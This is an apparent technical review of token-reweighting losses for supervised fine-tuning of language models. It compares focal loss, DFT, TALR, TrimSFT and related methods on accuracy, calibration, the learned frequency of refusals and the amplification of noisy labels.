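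They also ranked tokens by the probability the base model gave them before training. Most of the damage under cross-entropy came from the lowest tenth, and training on only the highest tenth gave the best results. Liu, Benjamin and Zador found almost the reverse on general instructions, where the quarter of tokens with the highest loss was the best quarter to train on. The experiments differ in data, models and scoring, so the value of hard tokens probably depends on the setting.

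TALR, short for token-adaptive loss reweighting, adjusts its strictness to the data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, look for weights that favour low-loss tokens without collapsing onto a few of them. With ℓ_i for the loss of token i, they minimise

Σ w_i ℓ_i + τ Σ w_i log w_i

over weights that sum to one. The first term favours easy tokens, and the second spreads the weight out. The solution is proportional to e^(−ℓ_i/τ), which equals p_i^(1/τ). In practice they skip the normalization, detach the weight and set a minimum below which it cannot fall. With τ = 1 and no minimum, TALR is the same as DFT.

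Lin and colleagues set τ to a typical token loss in the current batch, so a token's weight depends on how its loss compares with the rest of the batch. If τ is 0.3, a token at p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.10, and one at p = 0.01 would get about 0.0000002. Very hard tokens therefore get the minimum weight instead. As τ falls during training, a token's loss must fall with it for the token to keep the same weight.

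Hard tokens can become easier before the model trains on them directly. Lin and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on tokens with p above 0.2, and the share of tokens above that threshold grew from the first pass over the data to the second. They describe this as a curriculum in which the model starts with easy tokens and gradually takes in harder ones. In their medical data, the hard tokens often concerned specialist knowledge, such as the conversion factor for a drug dose, so a rule that always excluded them would omit some of what the dataset was meant to teach.

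Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations and found that the learning rate affected general skill more than TALR did. They measured general skill as an average over tests of instruction following, mathematics and code.

| Learning rate | Method | Medical accuracy | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | SFT | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000005 | TALR | 54.2% | 50.2% |
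| 0.000001 | SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.000001 | TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% |

At the higher rate, TALR preserved 12 more points of general skill than SFT. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth preserved 31 more points and lowered medical accuracy by only 2.4 points. Comparisons of weighting rules at a single learning rate can therefore miss a larger effect from the rate itself.

### TrimSFT and the logit gap

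TrimSFT, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, reduces the weight of both very hard and very easy tokens. It uses the logit gap Δ, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. This equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a gap of zero is a tie, and a negative gap means that the model prefers another token. The weight is a bell curve:

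w = exp(−(Δ − m)² / 2τ²)

Here m is the centre of the band and τ is its width, unrelated to the τ in TALR. The main experiments use m = 1.5 and τ = 0.8, so the weight peaks where the target is about 4.5 times as probable as the next most probable token. The next table shows the weights calculated from the formulas of three rules, at the positions used earlier to compare focal loss with MiLe loss.

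| Position | Probability of the target | DFT | Threshold at 0.2 | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable token, one competitor | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Twenty equally good continuations | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Model confident in a different token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Almost 0 |

DFT and the threshold treat the last two positions similarly because they use only the target's probability. TrimSFT gives them different weights: at an open position, the target is about as probable as the alternatives, so it keeps some weight, whereas a token that contradicts a confident prediction keeps almost none.

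### A direct test of focal loss

Jia and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of focal loss with rules that give hard tokens less weight. They trained six base models for one pass over 20,000 math problems with worked solutions, then sampled eight answers to every problem in five tests. Focal loss used γ = 2 and a detached weight. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Focal loss | DFT | TrimSFT |
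|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.98 | 3.16 | 4.14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.18 | 4.34 | 1.29 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.23 | 8.75 | 2.71 | 15.67 | 15.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.63 | 15.47 | 3.27 | 29.30 | 31.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.42 | 20.95 | 5.95 | 35.04 | 35.98 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.06 | 19.25 | 4.27 | 28.41 | 29.00 |

All six models scored lower with focal loss than with SFT. Focal loss also made the three Qwen models, which started out strongest at math, far worse than they were before training.

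Two variants, one that lowers the weight of only hard tokens and one that lowers the weight of only easy tokens, help to locate the cause. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with m = 1 and τ = 1, the hard-only variant scored 65.98% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems. Lowering the weight of both gave 62.80%, and the easy-only variant scored 28.75%, below the 40.02% of SFT. In the easy-only variant, 72% of the gradient came from tokens to which the model gave a lower probability than some other token.

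Jia and colleagues conclude that trimming only easy tokens makes a model perform worse than SFT, but this depends on where the trimming starts. With m = 3 or more, trimming only easy tokens scored between 40.9% and 42.5% on MATH500, slightly above SFT. On AIME24, a harder test, trimming both easy and hard tokens did better than trimming only hard tokens at most settings, but the difference is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

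The results also only partly support their explanation that a model learns most from tokens of intermediate difficulty. At τ = 1, moving the centre of the band from m = 1 to m = 6, where the target is already about 400 times as probable as its nearest rival, raised the average from 30.6% to 31.6%. Widening the band to τ = 6 at m = 1, which lets many hard tokens back in, lowered the average to 18.8%. Leaving out the hardest tokens seems to matter more than choosing a particular middle range, which agrees with the threshold results of Li, Qiu and colleagues.

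### Whether the focal baseline was fair

Jia and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate or the scale of the weights for focal loss. They trained every method with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00005, using the same schedule and batch size. They set γ = 2, a common choice for focal loss, without tuning it. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) objects to comparisons of this kind because the methods do not normalize their weights, and it tunes the learning rate separately for each method.

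The weights differ greatly in scale. Li, Qiu and colleagues measured a mean target probability of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on similar data before training. With that mean, the average focal weight at γ = 2 must lie between 0.04 and 0.2, however the probabilities are distributed. The average DFT weight would be 0.8, and *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports values of about 0.8 to 0.86 during training.

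Small weights alone cannot explain the focal scores. Updates that were too small would have left the model near its untrained score of 14.63%, but its score fell to 3.27%. Adam-type optimisers largely cancel any scaling shared by all the gradients, so the updates probably stayed near full size, with hard tokens contributing most of each one. A lower learning rate might therefore have limited the damage. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their medical models at rates 10 to 50 times lower, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) likewise found that higher rates increase forgetting.

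The sampling method may also have exaggerated the gap. Jia and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, choosing each token at random according to its predicted probability. If every token in a 300-token solution has a 1% chance of being an error that ruins the solution, about 5% of solutions avoid such an error, compared with about 22% if the chance is 0.5%. This method of testing therefore favors rules that sharpen predictions over rules that flatten them. Focal loss did leave more of the training tokens with small logit gaps. A test that always took the most probable token would show how much of the drop came from flatter predictions rather than lost skill. Sharpening probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since TrimSFT was also more likely than SFT, on most tests, to get at least one of eight answers right.

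The experiment therefore shows that focal loss at γ = 2 did serious harm under one common recipe. It doesn't show the best score focal loss could reach, and the size of the gap shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings. The direction of the gap is better supported, because Li, Qiu and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for their own losses, on one model per domain, and results changed little between 0.000001 and 0.0005. They did not include focal loss in these tests.

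### How the best rule depends on what the model already knows

Mathematics favours rules that trust the model, because recent base models have already seen a great deal of it. *Beyond Log Likelihood* examines what happens elsewhere, with 8 model backbones and 27 benchmarks. It places the main losses in one family:

loss = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The size of the gradient on the target's logit is p^α(1 − p). This peaks at p = α/(1 + α), so raising α moves the emphasis from hard tokens to easy ones. The table shows the gradient shares in the three-token example.

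| Loss | Token at p = 0.99 | Token at p = 0.5 | Token at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (α near 0) | 0.7% | 33.3% | 66.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.9% | 42.4% | 56.7% |
| α = 1 (same gradient as DFT) | 3.7% | 92.7% | 3.7% |
| α = 10 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues estimated how familiar each domain was by averaging the probability the untrained model gave to the target tokens. They compared cross-entropy with the loss 1 − p on mathematics, medical reasoning and figfont puzzles, which involve words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters. The last two columns show accuracy for one model in each domain.

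| Domain | Mean target probability before training | Example model | Cross-entropy | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | 0.50 to 0.59 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Figfont puzzles | 0.01 to 0.07 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, all four models scored higher with the loss 1 − p than with cross-entropy. In medicine, the average scores differed by less than two points on every model, and neither loss was ahead on all four. On the puzzles, every model did better with cross-entropy, although three of the four still solved fewer than 2%. Models trained with 1 − p solved none, and their answers were less similar to the correct words than those of the untrained models. When Li and colleagues varied α, accuracy in mathematics rose until about α = 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, the lowest value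 they tried, 0.1, worked best.

Further tests fit the same pattern. A model specialised in programming scored 77.8% on code when trained with the loss 1 − p and 74.7% with cross-entropy. In languages with little training data, cross-entropy did better. Zhu and colleagues had found that DFT failed on code with LLaMA-2-7B. Before training, that model solved only 20.3% of the tasks, compared with 63.6% for the specialised model. On general instructions, a judge preferred answers from the model trained with 1 − p in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

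Differences in training and sampling settings weaken some of this evidence. Li and colleagues used different learning rates for the three model sizes in the instruction test, from 0.00005 down to 0.000001, so differences between sizes may partly reflect the learning rate. They also sampled at temperature 1 in mathematics, but in medicine and on the puzzles they used temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token. The sharpening effect may therefore have enlarged the gain in mathematics.

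Besides prior knowledge, the difficulty and size of the dataset also matter. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds in controlled synthetic tests that DFT can beat SFT when the data are too difficult for the size of the dataset, although DFT has limited capacity to fit highly complex data. A model trained on a small, hard dataset may therefore overfit under cross-entropy and learn too little under DFT.

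### Why the ranking reverses

Li and colleagues support their account with a theorem about the first instant of training. It compares how fast two losses raise the probability of the true next token, which may differ from the label in the data. A model counts as strong if, at least 70% of the time, it gives the label and the true token a combined probability of at least 0.55, and as weak if it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Under these definitions and some simplifying assumptions, the loss 1 − p improves the strong model faster than cross-entropy does, and the weak model more slowly.

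To see the mechanism, suppose training could adjust the logits directly, and the model gives the true token a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each. Under cross-entropy, a small step on a correct label raises the true token's probability by 0.0135 times the step size, and a step on a wrong label lowers it by 0.1215 times the step size. These changes cancel on average when one label in ten is wrong. DFT multiplies the gain by 0.9 and the loss by 0.05, so the true token's probability still rises on average if fewer than two-thirds of the labels are wrong.

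Now suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens. Training on a correct label gains 0.0099, and training on a wrong one loses only 0.0001, because the model has almost no knowledge to damage. DFT multiplies both numbers by 0.01, so it learns 100 times more slowly. Adam could undo this scaling if every token were equally hard, but real text usually contains some predictable tokens, and DFT would give them most of the gradient.

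### What this implies for safety behaviours

The tests above cover mathematics, medicine, code, puzzles and general instructions, but none of the comparisons measures refusals or expressions of doubt. The right rule for a safety behaviour should depend on whether the model already has that behaviour, but this is an inference from the gradients.

Suppose a dataset teaches a model to refuse a certain kind of request. If an aligned model already gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.8, the gradient on that word's logit is 0.2 under cross-entropy and 0.16 under DFT, a small difference. If a base model gives the same word a probability of 0.01, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0099. The base model would barely learn to refuse under DFT, and a rule that excludes tokens with a probability below 0.2 would skip the word that decides whether the response is a refusal. Rules that give hard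 tokens less weight therefore suit behaviour that training should preserve or make more consistent, while cross-entropy is safer for behaviour that is new to the model.

The useful measurement for this choice is the probability of the deciding tokens. The mean target probability is a poor guide, because a dataset of refusals can have a high mean even if the model would almost never begin a refusal.

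### What a non-negative weight cannot do

All these rules, whichever tokens they favour, use weights of zero or more. Li and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that such a weight cannot reverse a token's direct effect on the logits. They conclude that reweighting can suppress what an example teaches but cannot teach the model the opposite. Suppose earlier training has taught a model to comply with dangerous requests, and the new data contain more examples of compliance. Giving those examples a weight of zero stops them from strengthening this habit, but it does not push the model towards refusing.

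Their alternative, SCALE, first fine-tunes a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way and then freezes it. Small gates then multiply the adapter's contribution in each part of the network by a factor λ, which can vary from token to token. A value between 0 and 1 weakens what the adapter learned, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. On three models, SCALE beat DFT in mathematics by 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 percentage points.

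SCALE trains its gates to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, so it depends on the model already favouring the right answer. In the two-answer example that Li and colleagues use to explain the method, if the model favours the wrong answer, training strengthens that error. SCALE could therefore also strengthen a harmful habit that the model follows confidently.

Li and colleagues also caution that their proof does not rule out reversing a habit through training. Examples of the opposite behaviour can still reverse it with ordinary positive weights, because their target tokens push the model in the desired direction. A developer who wants a model to stop complying with some kind of request therefore needs training responses that refuse it. The weighting rule can only change how strongly the model learns from those responses.

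## How a loss changes the frequency of a behaviour shown only sometimes

Training data often contain different responses to the same kind of prompt. Suppose 90% of the responses to one kind of question answer it directly, 10% begin with a refusal or a hedge, and nothing in the prompt indicates which will follow. A model that matched the data would refuse or hedge 10% of the time. Some losses train the model towards that rate, and others towards a much higher or lower one.

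### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) gives the usual definition for two outcomes: a rule is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one.

Cross-entropy meets this condition. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the first token of a refusal, and 1 − q the probability of the first token of a direct answer, with no other tokens in play. The average loss is

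−0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q)

and its slope is −0.1/q + 0.9/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.1.

The Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) and the spherical score are also strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) compares both with cross-entropy as losses for training language models from scratch. All three have the same optimum, which is to predict the true probabilities, but the Brier score converged most slowly and gave the worst results. The training settings came from earlier work with cross-entropy, which may explain part of the difference.

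### Where a weighted loss comes to rest

Token weights move the target. Let s_i be the true share of token i in the data, q_i its learned probability and w(q_i) its detached weight. Each target token contributes the logit gradients derived earlier, multiplied by its weight. Averaged over the data, the gradient on the logit of token j is

q_j × Σ s_i w(q_i) − s_j w(q_j)

Training comes to rest where this is zero for every token, which gives

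q_j = s_j w(q_j) / Σ s_i w(q_i)

The learned probability is thus proportional to the true share multiplied by the weight.

With focal loss at γ = 2, a refusal has the weight (1 − q)² and an answer has the weight q². Dividing the condition for the refusal by the condition for the answer gives

q / (1 − q) = (0.1 / 0.9) × (1 − q)² / q²

so the cube of the learned odds is 1/9. The odds are then 0.481, and q is 0.481/1.481, or about 32%. The two pushes on the refusal's logit confirm this. Refusals push it up by 0.1 × 0.675³ and answers push it down by 0.9 × 0.325³, and both products are about 0.031. Focal loss would therefore teach the model to refuse about three times as often as the data do.

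If the weight stays attached, the answer is slightly different. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the true share is then proportional to q_i / φ(q_i), where φ is the factor by which the full focal gradient differs from the plain one. Solving this numerically for a true share of 10% gives a learned share of about 31%. The paper also proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two options, it pulls the larger probability towards one half unless the true split is 50/50 or one option never occurs. In a similar example from *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024), 80 of 100 identical cases are positive, and focal loss at γ = 2 teaches a probability of about 0.62.

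The table applies the resting condition to several rules with detached weights. The rule with weight √q is the α = 0.5 case of the family in which Li and colleagues place cross-entropy and DFT.

| Rule | Weight on a target with probability q | Taught when the true share is 10% | Taught when the true share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1 − q | 25% | 9% |
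| Focal loss, γ = 2 | (1 − q)² | 32% | 18% |
| α = 0.5 | √q | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| DFT | q | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

The distortion is proportionally greater for rarer behaviours. At γ = 2, focal loss triples a share of 10% but multiplies a share of 1% by almost 18.

### Why DFT removes the rarer response

DFT has no resting point between the two extremes. Its weight is q for a refusal and 1 − q for an answer, so the average gradient on the refusal's logit is

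−0.1 × q(1 − q) + 0.9 × (1 − q)q = 0.8 × q(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q lies between 0 and 1, so gradient descent lowers the refusal's logit from any starting point, and q tends to zero. DFT is equivalent to maximising the average target probability, which gives the same result. That average is 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) here, which is largest when the model never refuses.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the probability of the correct option, and *SanSi* (2026) notes that it is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. Its remedy is to subtract the model's stated probability from the reward, which makes the expected gradient follow the Brier score.

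A threshold can also remove the behaviour. If training drops every token with a probability below 0.2, refusals lose all their weight once q falls below that level, while answers keep theirs. A behaviour with a true share of 10% therefore disappears, but one with a 30% share survives if the model starts above the threshold. A minimum weight, as in TALR, keeps the probability above zero. For DFT with a minimum of 0.01 and a true share of 10%, the resting condition gives a refusal probability of about 0.1%.

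### Weights that keep the true share

If a weight doesn't depend on which token the text contains, it cancels out of the condition for training to settle, so the learned share stays the same. The entropy weight in MiLe loss has this property if it is detached (no gradient flows through it), because entropy depends on the model's whole prediction at a position. The weight can change how quickly the model learns at that position without changing the balance between refusing and answering.

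The Brier score achieves the same result in another way. With two options, its gradient equals that of cross-entropy with a detached weight of 4q(1 − q), which is the same for both options. A target at q = 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.04. A loss can therefore give very hard tokens little weight and still train the model toward the correct frequency, provided it gives equally little weight to very easy tokens.

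Giving one behaviour a fixed extra weight multiplies its odds by that weight. If 10% of the training responses to a prompt are refusals, and a rule that upweights rare tokens gives the first token of a refusal three times the weight of the first token of an answer, the odds of refusal rise from 1/9 to 1/3. The model then learns to refuse 25% of the time instead of 10%. Unlike the distortion from focal loss, this factor does not depend on how common the behaviour is.

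*PriFT* proposes weighting each target by its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the weight stays the same throughout training. The learned odds then equal the odds in the data multiplied by the odds in the original model. If the original model refuses half the time, the fine-tuned model learns the true 10%. If the original refuses 80% of the time, the learned share is about 31%, and if it refuses 1% of the time, about 0.1%. The rarer response does not vanish as it does under DFT, but its frequency still depends on how often the original model produced it.

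### Several openings and several tokens

Focal loss has a smaller effect when many tokens are possible than in the two-option case. If every token has a low probability, (1 − q)² is close to 1 for all of them, so the weighting has little effect. Suppose refusals always begin with the same token, with a share of 10%, while direct answers begin with 90 different tokens, each with a share of 1%. A model trained with focal loss at γ = 2 then learns a refusal probability of 8.6% with a detached weight and 11.3% with the full gradient.

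The second figure is an example of an exception that Charoenphakdee and colleagues found. When there are many options, focal loss can make the most probable one more probable than it should be. With a detached weight, focal loss still flattens the prediction, which lowers the refusal's probability because the refusal is now the most common single opening.

DFT gives a more extreme result in this example. It maximises the average target probability, which is highest when the model always chooses the most common token, here the opening of the refusal. The model would therefore always refuse, even though refusals make up only 10% of the data. This could happen with real refusals because they tend to use stock phrases, although the first words of an answer are often just as standard.

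The result also depends on how the text divides into tokens. Suppose 20% of responses begin with "I", and half of those continue with a refusal. The true share of refusals is again 10%. Focal loss with a detached weight raises the first probability from 20% to 39% and leaves the second at 50%, so the model would refuse about 19% of the time. If the first token alone determined whether a response was a refusal, the model would refuse 32% of the time.

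Focal loss also affects the later tokens of a refusal, many of which are nearly certain once the refusal has begun. If the correct token has a true share of 99% and there is one alternative, focal loss at γ = 2 is minimised when the model gives the correct token a probability of only 82%. The chance of generating ten such tokens correctly in a row then falls from 90% to 14%. A model trained to this minimum could therefore start refusals more often and finish them less coherently.

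These figures assume that the model samples its output from the predicted probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, focal loss has no effect on the 90/10 choice, because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove, it preserves the order of the options. The direct answer still has a probability of 68%, against 32% for the refusal, so the model always gives the direct answer. A model trained with cross-entropy would also never refuse, although it learns the correct probability of 10%.

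### How real training departs from the calculation

Training usually stops before the refusal rate reaches its resting point, so the starting rate matters. Suppose an aligned model refuses 30% of prompts of this kind before fine-tuning on the 90/10 data. Cross-entropy lowers that rate, while focal loss at γ = 2 raises it slightly, because the resting point for focal loss is 32%. DFT initially lowers the rate almost as fast as cross-entropy does, since its average gradient on the refusal's logit is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for cross-entropy.

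DFT can also preserve a habit that is uncommon in the training data. A model that starts with a 1% probability of refusing would barely learn to refuse in a short training run, for the reason given earlier, even if 90% of the responses in the data were refusals. With unlimited training, it would come to refuse every prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the model cannot predict which prompts will receive a refusal. If the refused prompts differ in a way the model can detect, the true share of refusals is close to 100% on those prompts and close to zero on the rest, so focal loss has little to distort. The 90/10 case applies mainly to data in which the choice is arbitrary, for example because annotators disagreed about when to refuse.

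In most datasets, each prompt appears with only one response. A large enough model can memorise that response, which minimises both cross-entropy and focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues note that focal loss has the correct minimum when each example has a single certain label, though it isn't proper in general. To learn that a behaviour occurs 10% of the time, the model must generalise across similar prompts.

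Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether cross-entropy can teach frequencies in practice. They asked 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to produce one random number from a named distribution. One training method used ordinary cross-entropy with random draws from that distribution as targets. Another trained the model on the exact probability of every possible next token.

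They then sampled 1,000 outputs per prompt and measured the distance between those outputs and the requested distribution. Both methods cut this distance by a median factor of two to four on kinds of distribution left out of training, including simple two-outcome draws. Cross-entropy therefore moved output frequencies towards the requested ones, though not all the way. It needed each prompt to be repeated, with 16 new draws in each of two passes over the data, and took about ten times as many updates as training with exact probabilities. Some models became worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues did not test focal loss or DFT, and they trained on numbers rather than refusals.

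### Measured token probabilities under DFT

*PriFT* includes the closest measurement of how DFT changes individual token probabilities. It fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked the probabilities of the target tokens in 64 held-out examples, divided into five equal groups by their probability before training. Under DFT, the median probability rose rapidly towards 1 in the groups that started with high probability and fell towards 0 in the lowest groups. Ordinary SFT moved the groups in the same directions, but less strongly.

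This polarisation is consistent with the feedback in DFT's formula. It is only indirect evidence about the 90/10 case, because the tokens were grouped by the model's initial probabilities rather than by how often each token was correct in the data. A direct test would train a model on prompts with a known mixture of responses and count how often it produces each response afterwards.

The same work measured entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on mathematics. DFT left a large fraction of tokens with almost no entropy. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that fine-tuning often reduces uncertainty whatever the loss, across several model families. It is therefore more useful to compare DFT with other fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning with the frozen weights left entropy more widely spread than DFT did.

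Repeated sampling shows a similar narrowing. The next table gives average results over five mathematics tests, with 16 sampled answers to every problem.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy of one answer | Problems solved at least once in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| DFT's rule with frozen weights | 39.7% | 68.6% |

DFT made a model's single answer much more likely to be right, but over repeated attempts the model solved fewer different problems than it did before training. This can be a good trade-off in mathematics, where the answers the model stops giving are often wrong. But when the less common response is a deliberate refusal or hedge, losing it changes the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

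### Focal loss and calibration

Although the true probabilities do not minimise focal loss, several studies have found that it improves calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

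The difference between training and test data explains this. A large model trained for many passes with cross-entropy can fit its training labels almost perfectly and then become overconfident on new examples. Mukhoti and colleagues observed this in an image classifier. Late in training, its average loss on test images rose only because it grew more confident in its wrong predictions. Training with focal loss instead reduced the effect.

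Komisarenko and Kull show that, for two options, the distortion from focal loss is almost the same as a change of temperature, which divides all the logits by the same number. At γ = 2, the full focal gradient divides the log-odds by about 2.75, and the version with a detached weight divides them by exactly 3.

Suppose a model should be 80% confident, but overfitting has made it 98.5% confident. Its odds are about 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and dividing the log-odds by 3 brings the odds back to 4 to 1. If the model's confidence was already the correct 80%, the same division lowers it to 61%. Flattening therefore improves calibration only when the model was overconfident by roughly the amount that flattening removes.

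Mukhoti and colleagues found both outcomes across two text tasks. The figures compare cross-entropy with focal loss at γ = 3. The best temperature is the divisor for the logits that minimises calibration error on separate data. A value above 1 indicates overconfidence, and a value below 1 indicates underconfidence.

| Task | Loss | Calibration error | Best temperature | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
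| Sorting documents into 20 topics | Cross-entropy | 17.9% | 3.4 | 2.4% |
| Sorting documents into 20 topics | Focal | 8.7% | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Cross-entropy | 7.4% | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Focal | 16.1% | 0.5 | 1.8% |

On the topic task, focal loss halved the calibration error, although the model was still overconfident. On the sentiment task, it turned moderate overconfidence into stronger underconfidence and more than doubled the error. On both tasks, cross-entropy followed by a temperature correction gave a much lower error than focal loss alone.

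Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best γ for calibrating image classifiers depended on model size and dataset size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best γ was 0 for the smallest network, 1 for a medium one and 2 for the largest. When they cut the largest network's training data to a tenth, the best value rose to 3. This fits the overfitting explanation, since large networks trained on little data become the most overconfident. On most of 30 further datasets, focal loss was less suitable than cross-entropy.

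Early results with pretrained language models were more favourable to focal loss. Xiao, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 109-million-parameter model from 2018, with five losses on sentiment, logical inference and common-sense reasoning in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They recommended focal loss, which gave competitively low calibration error on all three tasks, on both familiar text and text from a different source. The Brier score did worse even though it is strictly proper, so a loss with the correct optimum on the training distribution does not guarantee good calibration on new examples.

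In these tasks, BERT chose one of two to four labels for a whole passage, whereas a generative model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and errors at one step affect the next. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) uses focal loss to train a separate classifier that judges whether recent language models' answers are correct, so the loss does not change the probabilities with which those models generate text.

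Recent generative models also vary in how much correction they need. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with ordinary cross-entropy on two question-answering datasets. Calibration error fell from 5.6% to 3.4% on CoQA, where the answers come from a supplied passage, but rose from 23.0% to 24.1% on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. They did not try focal loss. If the large error on TriviaQA reflects overconfidence, as is common in such models, flattening the predicted probabilities might reduce it, but the same flattening could easily make the nearly calibrated CoQA model underconfident.

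## How far extra weight on hard tokens amplifies wrong labels

Training text contains mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a worked solution or a date the source doesn't support. A model usually gives such a token a low probability, so a rule that gives hard tokens extra weight tends to give mistakes extra weight too. But hard tokens also include new information and arbitrary choices of wording, and a rule based only on the target's probability gives all three the same weight when their probabilities are equal. How far a rule amplifies errors therefore depends on how many of the hard tokens are errors and whether the errors are harder than the useful tokens.

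### A batch with 2% wrong tokens

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens. Twenty are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 0.01. Another 100 are informative and have a probability of 0.2. The remaining 880 are easy and have a probability of 0.95. The table shows each group's share of the gradient, calculated from the formulas, with detached weights for focal loss and DFT.

| Rule | Wrong tokens | Informative tokens | Easy tokens | Informative gradient divided by wrong gradient |
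|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.8% | 55.6% | 30.6% | 4.0 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 27.4% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 2.6 |
| DFT | 0.3% | 27.6% | 72.1% | 81 |

Even under plain training, the wrong tokens produce 14% of the gradient, though they make up only 2% of the text. Focal loss doubles their share of the gradient. It also raises the share of the informative tokens, because it removes nearly all the weight from the easy ones. DFT lowers both shares, but it lowers the share of the wrong tokens far more.

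The last column assumes that errors are harder than useful tokens. Suppose the informative tokens also have a probability of 0.01, as they might if they state facts the model has never seen. Every rule based on the target's probability then gives the informative tokens five times the gradient of the wrong ones, because there are five times as many. Under DFT the two groups together get less than 3% of the gradient, so the model avoids learning the errors but also learns almost nothing new.

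Some wrong tokens are easy for the model to predict. Those in a widespread misconception may have a probability of 0.5, and so may those in a mislabelled safety example that complies where it should refuse, if the model often complies anyway. If the 20 wrong tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the batch stays as before, their share is 7.5% under cross-entropy, 4.6% under focal loss and 8.0% under DFT. Focal loss favours hard tokens, so it amplifies errors that have a low probability but reinforces these easier ones the least of the three. DFT slightly amplifies the easier ones.

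### How many of the hardest tokens are errors

In some datasets, most of the hardest examples are faulty. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, examined 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to summarise news. Of these, 35% contained a fact missing from the source text, such as the word "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft release. A model can match such a headline only by guessing. The average loss of these headlines, summed over their tokens, was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained a fact missing from the source text.

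Their method, loss truncation, first trains on all the data normally, because losses are a poor guide to quality while the model is still untrained. It then keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses and skips every example whose loss is above a cut-off. On Gigaword, the cut-off removed 60% of examples. If only 35% of the headlines needed invented facts, as in the sample, it must also have removed at least 38% of the sound headlines.

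The trade was still worthwhile on this task. A quality score based on human ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowd workers rated factual accuracy at 3.79 for headlines from the truncated model, 3.63 for headlines written by people, and 3.51 for headlines from the standard model when a search procedure looked for the most probable headline. Kang and Hashimoto also kept only the most probable tenth of the headlines that the truncated model sampled, so the 3.79 does not come from truncation alone.

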